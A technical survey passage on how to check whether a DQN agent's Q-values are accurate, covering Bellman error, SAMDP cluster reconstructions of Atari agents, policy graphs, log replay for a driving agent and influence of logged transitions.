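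Saved states also make it possible to test the Q-values of actions the agent rejected. This is more useful than testing only the actions it takes in ordinary play, because many explanations compare the chosen action with a rejected one. A researcher can restore the saved state, force the rejected action once, and let the agent play greedily from then on. The average return estimates $Q^\pi$ for that action, and comparing it with the chosen action's average return shows how much better or worse the choice was. Neither van Hasselt and colleagues nor Nagarajan and colleagues made this comparison, so their results show that DQN's values are too high but not how wrong the predicted differences between actions are.

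### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

Playing out so many episodes is slow, and there is a tempting shortcut. True values satisfy a Bellman equation, so a researcher could take stored transitions and measure how far the network's outputs are from satisfying it. For a policy $\pi$, this *Bellman error* is

$$B(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in the next state. What matters for a reader of Q-values is the *value error*, $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that the first can be a very poor guide to the second. Substituting $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ into the definition makes the true values cancel and leaves

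$$B(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

The Bellman error therefore depends mostly on how the value error changes from one state to the next. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a network whose values are all 10 too high has a Bellman error of only $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1 along the path of play, the Bellman error has a magnitude of 1.99, although the values are ten times more accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

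The Bellman error hides errors that have the same direction in neighbouring states. This is a particular problem for DQN, because bootstrapping tends to produce such errors.

Bellman error is an even less reliable measure of value accuracy when transitions are missing from the data. For example, if one state leads to a second and every reward is 0, both true values are 0. Suppose the stored data contains only the transition from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that outputs 99 for the first state and 100 for the second has a Bellman error of $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$ on all the available data. Any other pair of values in the same ratio would also give an error of 0.

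Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in five simulated robot tasks. They fixed an expert policy, recorded datasets with different amounts of random noise in the actions, and used two methods to train networks to predict the expert's returns. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, trained the network towards targets from a frozen copy of itself, much as DQN does.

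| HalfCheetah task | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation, expert's own data | 0.96 | 3% |
| Direct minimisation, noisiest data | 0.09 | 50% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, expert's own data | 38.96 | 3% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, noisiest data | 144.04 | 25% |

As the data became noisier, the Bellman error from direct minimisation fell to a tenth of its previous level, but its predictions became far less accurate. On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error about 1,600 times higher than direct minimisation but half the value error.

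Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when the data came from the policy under evaluation and they compared only networks trained with the same algorithm. It can't be used to rank networks from different algorithms, though. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises was no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error, which is a reason not to treat a DQN's low training loss as evidence that its Q-values are right.

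### Accurate values and good play

An agent can play badly even if its predicted values match its returns perfectly. For example, an agent that never earns a reward has accurate values if it always predicts a return of zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, the only game where Double DQN didn't overestimate, the agents of Nagarajan and colleagues earned no reward.

Training can also settle on a bad policy even when the agent's Q-function can represent a better one. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (later retitled *Does DQN Learn?*), Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The variant used a replay buffer and a target network, but computed Q-values as a weighted sum of two features instead of using a neural network. One setting of the weights gave $Q^*$ exactly, and all three runs started from the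 same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a suboptimal one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

Their explanation divides the possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update pulls the weights towards a fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can settle there, even if the policy is poor. If it lies outside, the weights may cross into another region, where the average update pulls them towards a different point. In two neighbouring regions, the updates can also push the weights towards the shared border, and then the greedy policy flips back and forth indefinitely.

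Gopalan and Thoppe prove that these pulls determine where the weights can end up, but for a simpler algorithm than DQN. It uses linear features, has no replay buffer or target network, and draws states from the long-run distribution of the current ε-greedy policy. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Under every ε-greedy policy, the states visited settle into a single long-run distribution.
- The features are linearly independent, and both features and rewards are bounded.
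- The step sizes shrink at a standard rate.
- A condition on the average updates keeps the weights from growing without limit. Q-learning doesn't always meet this condition, and where it fails, the result covers only runs in which the weights stay bounded anyway.

The theorem does not guarantee a good policy. In a second small problem, the algorithm always converges to the worst of the four possible policies. By the same analysis, Q-learning does reach $Q^*$ when each state-action pair has its own table entry.

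This shows that an agent of this kind can fail to find $Q^*$ even when its network can represent it and it has enough data. Comparing predictions with returns might not expose the failure, because the agent could predict the returns of its poor policy quite accurately. The result doesn't prove that a DQN with a neural network will learn a bad policy in Atari, where it often plays well.

A Q-network can be trained directly on returns instead of by bootstrapping, which may seem natural if returns are the measure of its accuracy. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried both methods for an agent that operates an Android phone from screenshots. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, supplied features of the screen and the proposed action, and a small network computed a Q-value from them. A separate policy then learned to imitate whichever of 16 candidate actions had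 the highest Q-value.

On web-shopping tasks, the policy that collected the data succeeded 25.0% of the time. The agent succeeded 37.5% of the time with Q-values fitted to observed returns and 58.0% with bootstrapped Q-values. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the returns. In the examples they show, the bootstrapped values also agreed better with human judgements of which actions made progress.

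These results measure how useful the Q-values were for choosing actions, not how closely they matched returns. Noise may be only part of the explanation, because the recorded returns reflect how the weaker, data-collecting policy continued after each action, while bootstrapping can estimate what a better policy would achieve. Returns can therefore be a good test of a fixed policy's values but a poor training signal for improving that policy. The features also mattered, since the bootstrapped version reached only 31.9% without an extra training stage to make them sensitive to the effects of actions.

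### Which explanations survive wrong values

The size of the predicted values arguably matters little, since a DQN agent acts only on their ranking. There is some evidence for this. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the values, and in Breakout it averaged 401 points, compared with 375 for Double DQN.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found that more accurate or lower values didn't reliably come with better play. Their main version of Deep Double Q-learning, which shares most of one network between its two sets of Q-values, scored 31% higher than Double DQN overall. The version with two separate networks scored 23% higher than Double DQN, and its values were often too low instead of too high. Giving each of those networks its own replay buffer lowered the values further and made play substantially worse.

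But the reply doesn't hold everywhere, as the collapses in Asterix and Wizard of Wor show. Whether a particular DQN ranks actions correctly is a separate question, and forcing the alternative actions from saved states is the direct way to answer it. How much an explanation depends on the answer varies with what it claims:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent went left because left had the highest Q-value | Only that the network gave these outputs |
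| Changing these pixels would have made the agent go right | Only that the network responds this way |
| Going left was better than going right | The ranking of the two actions is correct |
| Going left was worth 0.3 more than going right | The errors in the two values are equal |
| The agent's prospects improved after the move | The error changed less than the true value did |
| The agent will collect a discounted reward of 5.4 | The value itself is correct |

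The first two claims are about the network, and they hold however much it overestimates values. The others are about the game, and a correct ranking of actions is enough to support only one of them. Suppose two actions are truly worth 5.0 and 4.7. A network that outputs 9.0 and 8.7 overestimates both by 4.0 but gets the difference right. One that outputs 9.0 and 7.7 still chooses the better action, but it overstates the difference as 1.3 instead of 0.3.

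## Rebuilding values from clustered game trajectories

A researcher can build a small model of the agent's play and compute values from it, instead of comparing each Q-value with the return that followed it. The researcher sorts recorded states into a few groups, measures how the agent moves between groups and the reward it earns on the way, and solves for the value of each group. Zahavy and colleagues did this in the extended version of *Graying the black box*, using DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

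The result is a Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a task mathematically, by its states, actions, rewards and the chance of reaching each next state. The SAMDP replaces single states with clusters of states, and single actions with longer stretches of play. With about 20 clusters, the whole model fits on one page.

### From activations to a map

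Zahavy and colleagues ran each trained agent and recorded 120,000 states. The agent played almost greedily; *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), an earlier paper on the same model, reports 5% random actions. For each state, the researchers saved the DQN's value estimate and the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. The network computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, so states with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values. Very different activations can also produce the same Q-value.

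To plot the data, they first compressed the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that neighbours in the original space stay close together. Distances between far-apart groups on the map are much less reliable.

The researchers first read the maps by hand. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and clicked on points to see the matching screens. The SAMDP was meant to automate this slow work.

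### Clusters that respect time order

The procedure starts from K-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each point was a game state, described by its two coordinates on the map and the DQN's value estimate, all rescaled to have the same spread.

Ordinary K-means ignores the order of the states, so the agent can seem to jump into another cluster for a single step and back again. Zahavy and colleagues therefore assigned each state $x_t$ together with the $w$ states before it and the $w$ states after it:

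$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. This is equivalent to assigning each state by the average position of its window. Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and five consecutive states lie at 1, 2, 6, 1 and 2. Ordinary K-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10. With $w = 2$, the window's average is 2.4, so the state stays with its neighbours.

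Clustering also works well only if the states are represented in suitable coordinates. Zahavy and colleagues show this with an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and then returns. The two routes overlap, so clusters based on position mix steps from both, and the model can't predict where the agent will go next. When the researchers mirrored the position of every state in which the agent had already reached the ball, the clusters matched the two halves of the trip. For the Atari games, they relied on the DQN's hidden layer to separate such states by itself.

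### Solving for the cluster values

Zahavy and colleagues treat each move from one cluster to another as a *skill*. The start and end clusters define it, and the model doesn't describe the actions in between. From the recorded play, they estimated three quantities for each skill:

- the duration $k_{ij}$, which is the average number of steps between entering cluster $i$ and leaving it for cluster $j$
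- the reward $R_{ij}$, which is the average discounted reward earned during those steps
- the probability $P_{ij}$, which is the share of departures from cluster $i$ that lead to cluster $j$.

The value of a cluster then follows from a Bellman equation in which one skill takes the place of one action:

$$V(c_i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} V(c_j)\right).$$

There is one such equation per cluster, and a computer can solve them all at once. If $r$ lists the average reward for leaving each cluster, and $\gamma^k P$ is the table of probabilities with each entry discounted for its duration, the solution is

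$$v_{\text{SAMDP}} = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r.$$

If an agent always alternates between clusters A and B, it might earn 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With $\gamma^k = 0.9$, which corresponds to skills of about ten decisions, $V_A = 1 + 0.9 V_B$ and $V_B = 0.9 V_A$, so $V_A = 5.26$ and $V_B = 4.74$.

To score a model, Zahavy and colleagues compute a value error:

$$\text{VMSE} = \frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{SAMDP}} \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

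The abbreviation stands for "value mean square error", although the formula gives a relative distance. Ideally, $v$ would be the true value of each cluster, but nobody knows the true values, so the researchers used the DQN's own value estimate, averaged over the states in the cluster. If the DQN's averages in the example are 5 and 5, each differs from the reconstructed value by 0.26, and the value error is about 0.05.

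The extended paper prints the solution with a plus sign, as $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$, but the Bellman equation requires a minus sign. With a plus sign, the example would give cluster B a value of −4.74, even though no reward in it is negative. Baram and colleagues print the same sign, and so do Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, a workshop paper on the method. The version that Zahavy and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016 contains neither the SAMDP nor the formula. The computation behind the results probably used the correct sign, because the plus sign would have produced values far from the DQN's, and the plotted values are close to them.

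Two approximations affect the reconstructed values more than they might seem to.

The first is that the model uses average durations. If a skill takes either 1 step or 99 steps with equal probability, its average duration is 50, and the model multiplies the value of what follows by $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. The correct factor, averaged over the two durations, is about 0.68, so the model underestimates that value by about a tenth.

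Zahavy and colleagues also dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1. Suppose that, from a hypothetical cluster, the agent earns 1 and returns to the same kind of position 92% of the time, but loses the ball and ends the episode 8% of the time. With $\gamma^k = 0.9$, the cluster's value is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.92) \approx 5.8$. Dropping the 8% transition and rescaling the remaining probability to 1 would raise the value to 10.

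### Tunnels, divers and the bonus box

Most of the findings about the three games come from reading the maps by hand. In Breakout, the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks. Three clusters covered the digging and differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open. The DQN's value estimate rose as the tunnel deepened and peaked when it opened, just before the agent began to score quickly.

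The SAMDP recovered most of this structure automatically. In the 20-cluster workshop version, Ben Zrihem and colleagues describe a cluster that had one main exit and an average screen showing the agent carving the left tunnel. Clusters with several exits had blurrier average screens, and it was harder to say what the agent was doing in them.

Another Breakout cluster came from a bug in the emulator, which sometimes let the ball pass through a tunnel that was not quite open. The DQN gave these states high values, as it did after a normal breakthrough. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. They may be right, but a ball above the bricks is also visible in the pixels, so the pixels alone could explain the high values.

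The maps also showed weaknesses in the agent. In a Breakout game with only a few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

In Seaquest, the DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The player earns points immediately for shooting enemies, but earns points for rescuing divers only after bringing six to the surface. The DQN's value estimates followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. They didn't rise when a diver was nearby or on board, or when the agent was about to refill its air. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, but it did learn not to surface completely without a diver.

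Whether the DQN undervalues divers, as it seems to, depends on whether its output should match $Q^\pi$, the agent's own return, or $Q^*$, the return under optimal play. An agent that never holds more than two divers never receives the reward for six, so a low value could be accurate for $Q^\pi$ and still be far below $Q^*$. A diver does help this agent survive longer by letting it refill its air, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the extra play adds little to the value unless the air is about to run out.

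Zahavy and colleagues blame both the delay and reward clipping, which shrinks the bonus for six divers. Clipping had a clearer effect in Pacman, where an ordinary brick is worth 1 point and an occasional bonus box is worth 100. After clipping, both are worth 1. States where the box was visible formed their own cluster, and the DQN gave them low values.

Again, the network may have predicted its training rewards correctly. Clipping explains why the box added no more than a brick would, but not why these states had lower values than others. There may have been fewer bricks within reach when the box appeared. Training the same agent on unclipped rewards would distinguish between the two explanations.

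The Pacman agent did seek out the four bonus bricks in the corners of the maze, always in much the same order. Clipping reduced their reward from 5 to 1 as well, but unlike the box, these bricks make the ghosts harmless for a while, which protects later rewards.

At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so DQN fills the gaps with blank ones. These initial states formed small, separate groups on the maps, and Zahavy and colleagues report that the DQN gave them wrong values. They suggest copying the first frame instead of using blanks.

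A researcher can check this without finishing a game. After three decisions the blank frames are gone, and if the agent has earned nothing by then, the value of the first state should be about $0.99^3 = 0.97$ times the value of the fourth. If the ratio is far from this, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Fitting the model and testing the fit

K-means results depend on the settings, so Zahavy and colleagues built many candidate models, with 15 to 25 clusters and windows of $w = 1$ to 7. They ranked the candidates separately by value error, by how close together the states in each cluster were, by how rarely play crossed between clusters, and by how predictable the next cluster was. They then went down all four rankings in parallel until one candidate had appeared in every list.

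Baram and colleagues found that in Breakout, large windows gave fewer crossings between clusters than small windows but made the clusters more scattered, so no setting was best on every measure.

The selected models had cluster values very similar to the DQN's averages. To see whether this could be luck, the researchers built 10,000 models with random clusters, and none beat the selected model on any of the four criteria.

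Random clusters are a weak baseline because they mix states from every stage of a game, so they can hardly be compact or predictable. The comparison may also have been unfair. With 15 to 25 random clusters, the average probability of moving to any other given cluster is only 0.04 to 0.07. If Zahavy and colleagues also applied their cutoff of 0.1 to the random models, it would have removed most of the transitions, and with them most of the reconstructed value. A stronger baseline would cluster the raw screens, or the activations of an untrained network, in the same way as the DQN's activations.

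Zahavy and colleagues conclude that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to, and that the way it groups states helps explain its success. But consecutive screens are nearly identical and usually have similar values, so almost any reasonable network would place them near each other. The clusters show that an observer can predict the agent's progress from its activations, but not that the network predicts this progress or uses the prediction to choose actions. Taufeeque and colleagues could make that kind of claim about their Sokoban agent because editing its activations changed its behaviour.

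Baram and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: the clusters determine the skills, so any flaw in the clustering carries over to them.

Two other tests used the total reward from whole games, which the DQN doesn't supply. The best exit from each cluster is the one with the highest $R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} V(c_j)$, using the reconstructed values. In most clusters, the agent earned more in games where it took this exit more often. This correlation is partly built in, because an exit ranks highly if it led to reward in the recorded games. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also computed the best exits from one set of games and compared them with the agent's moves in another set. The agent's moves matched the best exits more closely in the highest-scoring games than in the lowest-scoring ones.

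### Stopping games that are going badly

In the last experiment, Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the SAMDP could be used to detect when an agent should hand over control. They built the model from 100 training games, then estimated one set of transition probabilities, $T^+$, from the highest-scoring of these games and another, $T^-$, from the lowest-scoring. They followed 60 test games through the clusters and stopped a game as soon as its transitions became more likely under $T^-$ than under $T^+$.

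Suppose, using invented numbers, that in good games the agent goes from digging to a breakthrough 80% of the time and falls back 20% of the time, while in bad games each happens half the time. A new game that falls back once and then breaks through has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ under $T^+$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ under $T^-$. The rule would already have stopped the game after the first move, when the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.5.

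Baram and colleagues give the scores behind the reported gains:

| Game | Average score, all test games | Average score, games not stopped | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

These gains, which both papers present as improvements in performance, come from leaving the stopped games out of the average. No person or other agent took over those games. For example, if 30 Breakout games scored 400 and 30 scored 186, the average would be 293. Stopping the 30 weaker games would raise the reported average to 400 without improving the score of any game. Whether a handover would help depends on how early the warning comes and how well the replacement plays from there.

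The experiment shows that the agent's path through the clusters carries some information about its final score, even in games the researchers hadn't used to build the model. With 60 games, the small difference in Pacman could easily be due to chance. The stopping rule uses only the transition probabilities, so its success isn't evidence that the reconstructed values are accurate.

### Agreement with the network and accuracy about the game

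Zahavy and colleagues compared the SAMDP's values with the DQN's averages to test the SAMDP, treating the DQN's values as correct. The close match therefore can't also confirm that the Q-values are right. It is still some evidence about them, since the SAMDP uses rewards and transitions from real play, and such a match would be hard to get if the network's values were ten times too high.

The selection procedure favours reconstructions that agree with the DQN's values, which are usually too high. When they are, an accurate reconstruction should disagree with them, which increases its value error. A candidate whose mistakes raise its values, for example by dropping rare losses, can then score better than an accurate one.

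The DQN's value estimate is also one of the three clustering coordinates, which can hide its errors. Suppose 90 states are truly worth 8 and 10 are worth 2, but the network values all 100 at 8. Clustering partly by the network's estimate makes all 100 more likely to share a cluster. The network's average for that cluster is 8, and the true average is only 7.5% lower, at 7.4, even though the estimates for ten states are four times their true value. If those ten states had their own cluster, the error would be obvious.

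An independent check would have to keep the DQN's values out of the construction and bring in returns from new games:

1. Cluster the states without the value coordinate, and choose between models without using the value error.
2. Let the agent play new games under the same conditions as for checking Q-values directly against returns.
3. Assign the new states to the existing clusters and average the discounted returns that follow the states in each cluster.
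4. Compare these returns with both the network's averages and the reconstructed values.

The returns make it possible to tell apart cases that the value error confuses. The numbers below are invented and describe a single cluster:

| Network's average | Reconstructed value | Average return in new games | Value error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 0.01 | The network and the model are both about right on average |
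| 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 0.01 | The network and the model are both too high |
| 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.36 | The model is about right and the network is too high |

Even this would test only cluster averages of state values. The SAMDP has no values for the actions the agent rejected, so it can't show whether the DQN ranked the actions in a state correctly.

### Abstract policy graphs

Later work on *abstract policy graphs* provides part of the missing check. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) object that the t-SNE maps require a person to form and interpret the groups. Their method instead describes each group by explicit conditions, such as "the agent has items 2 and 3". Each group becomes a node in a graph, and the arrows between nodes show the agent's action and the probability of each next group.

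The method needs a fixed policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, which could come from a replay buffer. It discards transitions in which the recorded action differs from the one the finished policy would take. It then sorts the remaining states by action and splits the groups further, using features that are either 0 or 1. The importance of a feature $f$ within a group is

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

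where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of those states. If half the states in a group have the feature, and the averages are 8 and 4, its importance is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The procedure keeps splitting on the feature whose importance is furthest from zero until every feature in every group falls below a threshold.

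Because the method measures the importance of one feature at a time, it can miss combinations. Suppose a state is worth 8 if two binary features are equal and 4 if they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. The average value is then 6 when either feature is 0 and also when it is 1, so both features have an importance of zero and the method doesn't split the group.

Topin and Veloso tested the graphs in PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task in which the agent needs some items to make others. With 15 items, it has 32,768 states, few enough to compute exactly what the agent will do. The graphs consistently predicted the agent's later actions when the task had no randomness. When making an item only sometimes used up its ingredients, the predictions became steadily less accurate for actions further ahead. In a separate test, graphs built from 10% of the states were over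 93% accurate at identifying whether a feature mattered in a given state.

This is a valid test of predicted behaviour, because the correct answers came from the task itself, but it doesn't test the values. Topin and Veloso computed the value function with value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update over every state until the values stop changing, so they had no network errors to detect. If they had used a DQN's estimates instead, their method would have treated them as correct and could have merged states that are alike only according to the network's estimates.

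Saulières lists nine methods published between 2019 and 2024, including Topin and Veloso's, that turn a trained policy into a graph. If a graph assigns each state to a node, a researcher could label every node with the average return from its states in new games. Comparing these averages with the network's values would show where the network is wrong, as long as those values were not used to form the nodes.

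## Rebuilding values from logged experience

Clustering reduces thousands of recorded states to about twenty averages. A researcher can instead keep every recorded transition and compute values from the log. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a simulated self-driving car and traces some of the car's decisions to single moments in training. Unlike a DQN, this agent keeps its Q-values in a table, which makes the calculation exact.

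### Replaying a driving agent's training log

The car drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, using seven coarse features such as the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object. It earns reward for progress and a bonus of 50 for reaching the goal. It loses 100 for leaving the road and 1 for minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane.

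For every update of the table, the log stores the transition, the step size and a label for any safety event. Irfan and colleagues call an update with such an event a "bad experience". They take the table as it stood before a training stage and apply the logged updates again, in the original order, under three conditions:

- FULL applies every update.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties.

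The values from FULL match the trained agent's Q-values exactly, but only because the replay repeats the same arithmetic on the same numbers. The replay shows what these values depend on. Irfan and colleagues don't compare the Q-values with observed returns or any other independent estimate, so the match doesn't show whether they are accurate.

In the last training stage, a 232-metre loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, FULL reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts, while SKIP and NEUTRALIZE never did. In an earlier stage with only the pedestrian, FULL succeeded 34 times, SKIP 32 times and NEUTRALIZE 10 times. Removing the penalties (NEUTRALIZE) did more harm there than deleting the bad experiences (SKIP), probably because dangerous actions still earned reward for progress. In three of the six stages, the conditions differed by at most two successful starts. The bad experiences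 made up 22% of the updates in the last stage. No comparison removed as many ordinary updates, so some of the collapse may come from changing so much of the log.

Irfan and colleagues then examined 47 decisions made shortly before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. For each one, they searched for a small group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralization would make the trained agent choose the failing action. They found such a group for 46 of the 47 decisions, and in 25 cases a single experience was enough to change the agent's choice.

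In one example, the agent preferred braking and steering left to driving straight on with the throttle open, by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, driving straight on in the same state had taken the car off the road. Without the single update from that step, the agent prefers driving straight on by 1.49. With the update but without its penalty, the agent still prefers braking, by 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total shift of 7.63, and the rest comes from the ordinary reward and the end of the episode.

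Some of these explanations may be so short because the choices were close. In the last stage, the median gap between the two highest Q-values was only 0.009. Removing ordinary experiences of the failing action also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had any.

The same replay would be much harder for a DQN, because removing one transition would change weights that every state shares, and each removal would require another training run.

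### Three estimates from one log

A log can support several values for the same action. Suppose the action "go" always leads from state A to state B with no reward. At B, action x earns a reward of 1, action y earns 0, and either one ends the episode. The log contains five episodes with x and five with y, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The simplest estimate is the average observed return. After "go", the return was 0.9 five times and 0 five times, so the average is 0.45. This estimates the value of following the behaviour policy, which chose x half the time.

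*Fitted Q evaluation* estimates the value of a policy that the researcher chooses. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it for data that other policies have already collected. It starts with an arbitrary Q-function, computes a target for every logged transition, fits a new Q-function to the targets, and repeats. In round $k$, the target for transition $i$ is

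$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s'_i, \pi(s'_i)\big),$$

where $\pi(s'_i)$ is the action that the chosen policy would take in the next state. The logged episode may have continued with a different action.

If all values start at 0, the first round gives x a value of 1 and leaves y and "go" at 0. In the second round, "go" gets 0.9 if the chosen policy takes x at B, and 0 if it takes y. If the policy picks between them at random, averaging over its actions gives "go" a value of 0.45 again.

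Q-learning on the recorded transitions uses the highest action value in the next state instead of the value of the action the policy takes there. It gives "go" a value of $0.9 \times \max(1, 0) = 0.9$.

| Estimate | Value of "go" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed return | 0.45 | How much reward followed "go" in the log? |
| Fitted Q evaluation, policy takes x | 0.9 | How much would this policy earn after "go"? |
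| Fitted Q evaluation, policy takes y | 0 | How much would this policy earn after "go"? |
| Q-learning on the log | 0.9 | How much could the best policy earn after "go"? |

The answers 0.45 and 0.9 are both correct because they are for different policies. So a gap between a DQN's Q-value and the average return in its replay buffer doesn't by itself mean the Q-value is wrong.

The choice of estimate matters most when the agent has learned something wrong. Suppose a DQN values x at 0.6 and y at 0.7. It will take y, and bootstrapping pulls its value for "go" towards $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The agent will actually earn nothing, and fitted Q evaluation of its greedy policy gives 0. Q-learning on the log gives 0.9, which would make the network's value look too low.

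To apply fitted Q evaluation to a DQN, a researcher would freeze the agent and train a fresh network on the log, using the agent's greedy action in every target. The rewards, discount factor and episode endings would be the same as in the agent's training. Starting the network from the DQN's weights would make the check less independent. Even a fresh network can be wrong, especially when the data are noisy, as Fujimoto and colleagues found in their robot tests.

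Q-learning on the replay buffer is a weaker check. It uses the same kind of target as the DQN's training, on some of the same transitions, so it may well reproduce the DQN's mistakes.

### Transitions that decide the estimate

An estimate from thousands of transitions can still depend on just a few of them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure this by asking how much the estimated value $\hat v$ of a policy would change without transition $j$:

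$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v.$$

In the log above, each x transition has zero influence, because four identical ones would remain if it were removed. If the log contained only one x transition, removing it would lower the value from 0.9 to 0 for a policy that takes x.

Refitting the estimate after every removal would be slow, so Gottesman and colleagues derive exact formulas for the effect of a removal in two simple forms of fitted Q evaluation. Their experiments use the form that estimates the value of a state and action by averaging over all logged transitions with the same action and a similar state. They flag any transition whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5%, and a domain expert then judges whether the transition is typical.

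An influential transition needs no such judgement if it is a dead end, meaning it leads to a state where the log has no similar example of the policy's next action. The data then can't support an evaluation of the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth. The policy they evaluated gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped until month 30. The behaviour policy usually did the same but sometimes acted at random.

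| Simulated data | Error in the estimated value | Transitions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable responses | Under 1% | None |
| Fewer patients | 38% | A sequence ending in a dead end |
| Some randomness in responses | 8% | Several typical responses |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | Several atypical responses |

In the last two cases, the size of the influence alone doesn't show which estimate to trust. Gottesman and colleagues argue that a doctor would accept the typical responses and reject the atypical ones, but they didn't test this in the simulation.

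Gottesman and colleagues worked with an intensive-care doctor on real hospital records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Their method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions in the evaluation data, which came from 346 patient records. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody treated, but the patient was alert and the neighbouring readings were stable. The doctor judged the drop to be a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. In another case, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected each record, its flagged transition no longer had a high influence.

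A log without influential transitions can still give a wrong estimate. If a faulty sensor makes the same error a hundred times, removing one of those readings barely changes the estimate. Influence also depends on the estimator. On the same cancer data, three methods that reweight observed returns each had a different set of five most influential trajectories.

### The influence of experiences on the agent

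Removing a transition from training, unlike removing it from an evaluation, could change how the agent plays. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates this effect for simulated walking robots. Its agents use Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a policy and Q-values from a replay buffer.

The direct way to measure an experience's influence on an agent is to retrain the agent without it. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that repeating this for all of their humanoid robot's experiences would take 462 days, even removing 5,000 at a time. They instead assign each group of experiences a random mask that switches off about half of the network's parameters during training on that group. Running the network with only those parameters switched on then approximates an agent that never saw the group, and the whole process took about a day.

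In one test, the half of the network trained on an experience predicted that experience's target better than the other half did for over 90% of experiences. The test is modest because it covers only the direction of the effect, and only on the same experience. The proof behind the method also assumes that each experience dominates the half of the network trained on it, which is hard to reconcile with many experiences sharing the same weights.

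Hiraoka and colleagues then looked for the most harmful group of experiences in the two worst of ten training runs. For the Hopper robot, switching to the half of the network not trained on that group raised the return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. For the humanoid, the same switch reduced the relative gap between Q-values and observed returns from about 30 to 20 on the paper's scale. The experiences that harmed Q-values tended to be older ones.

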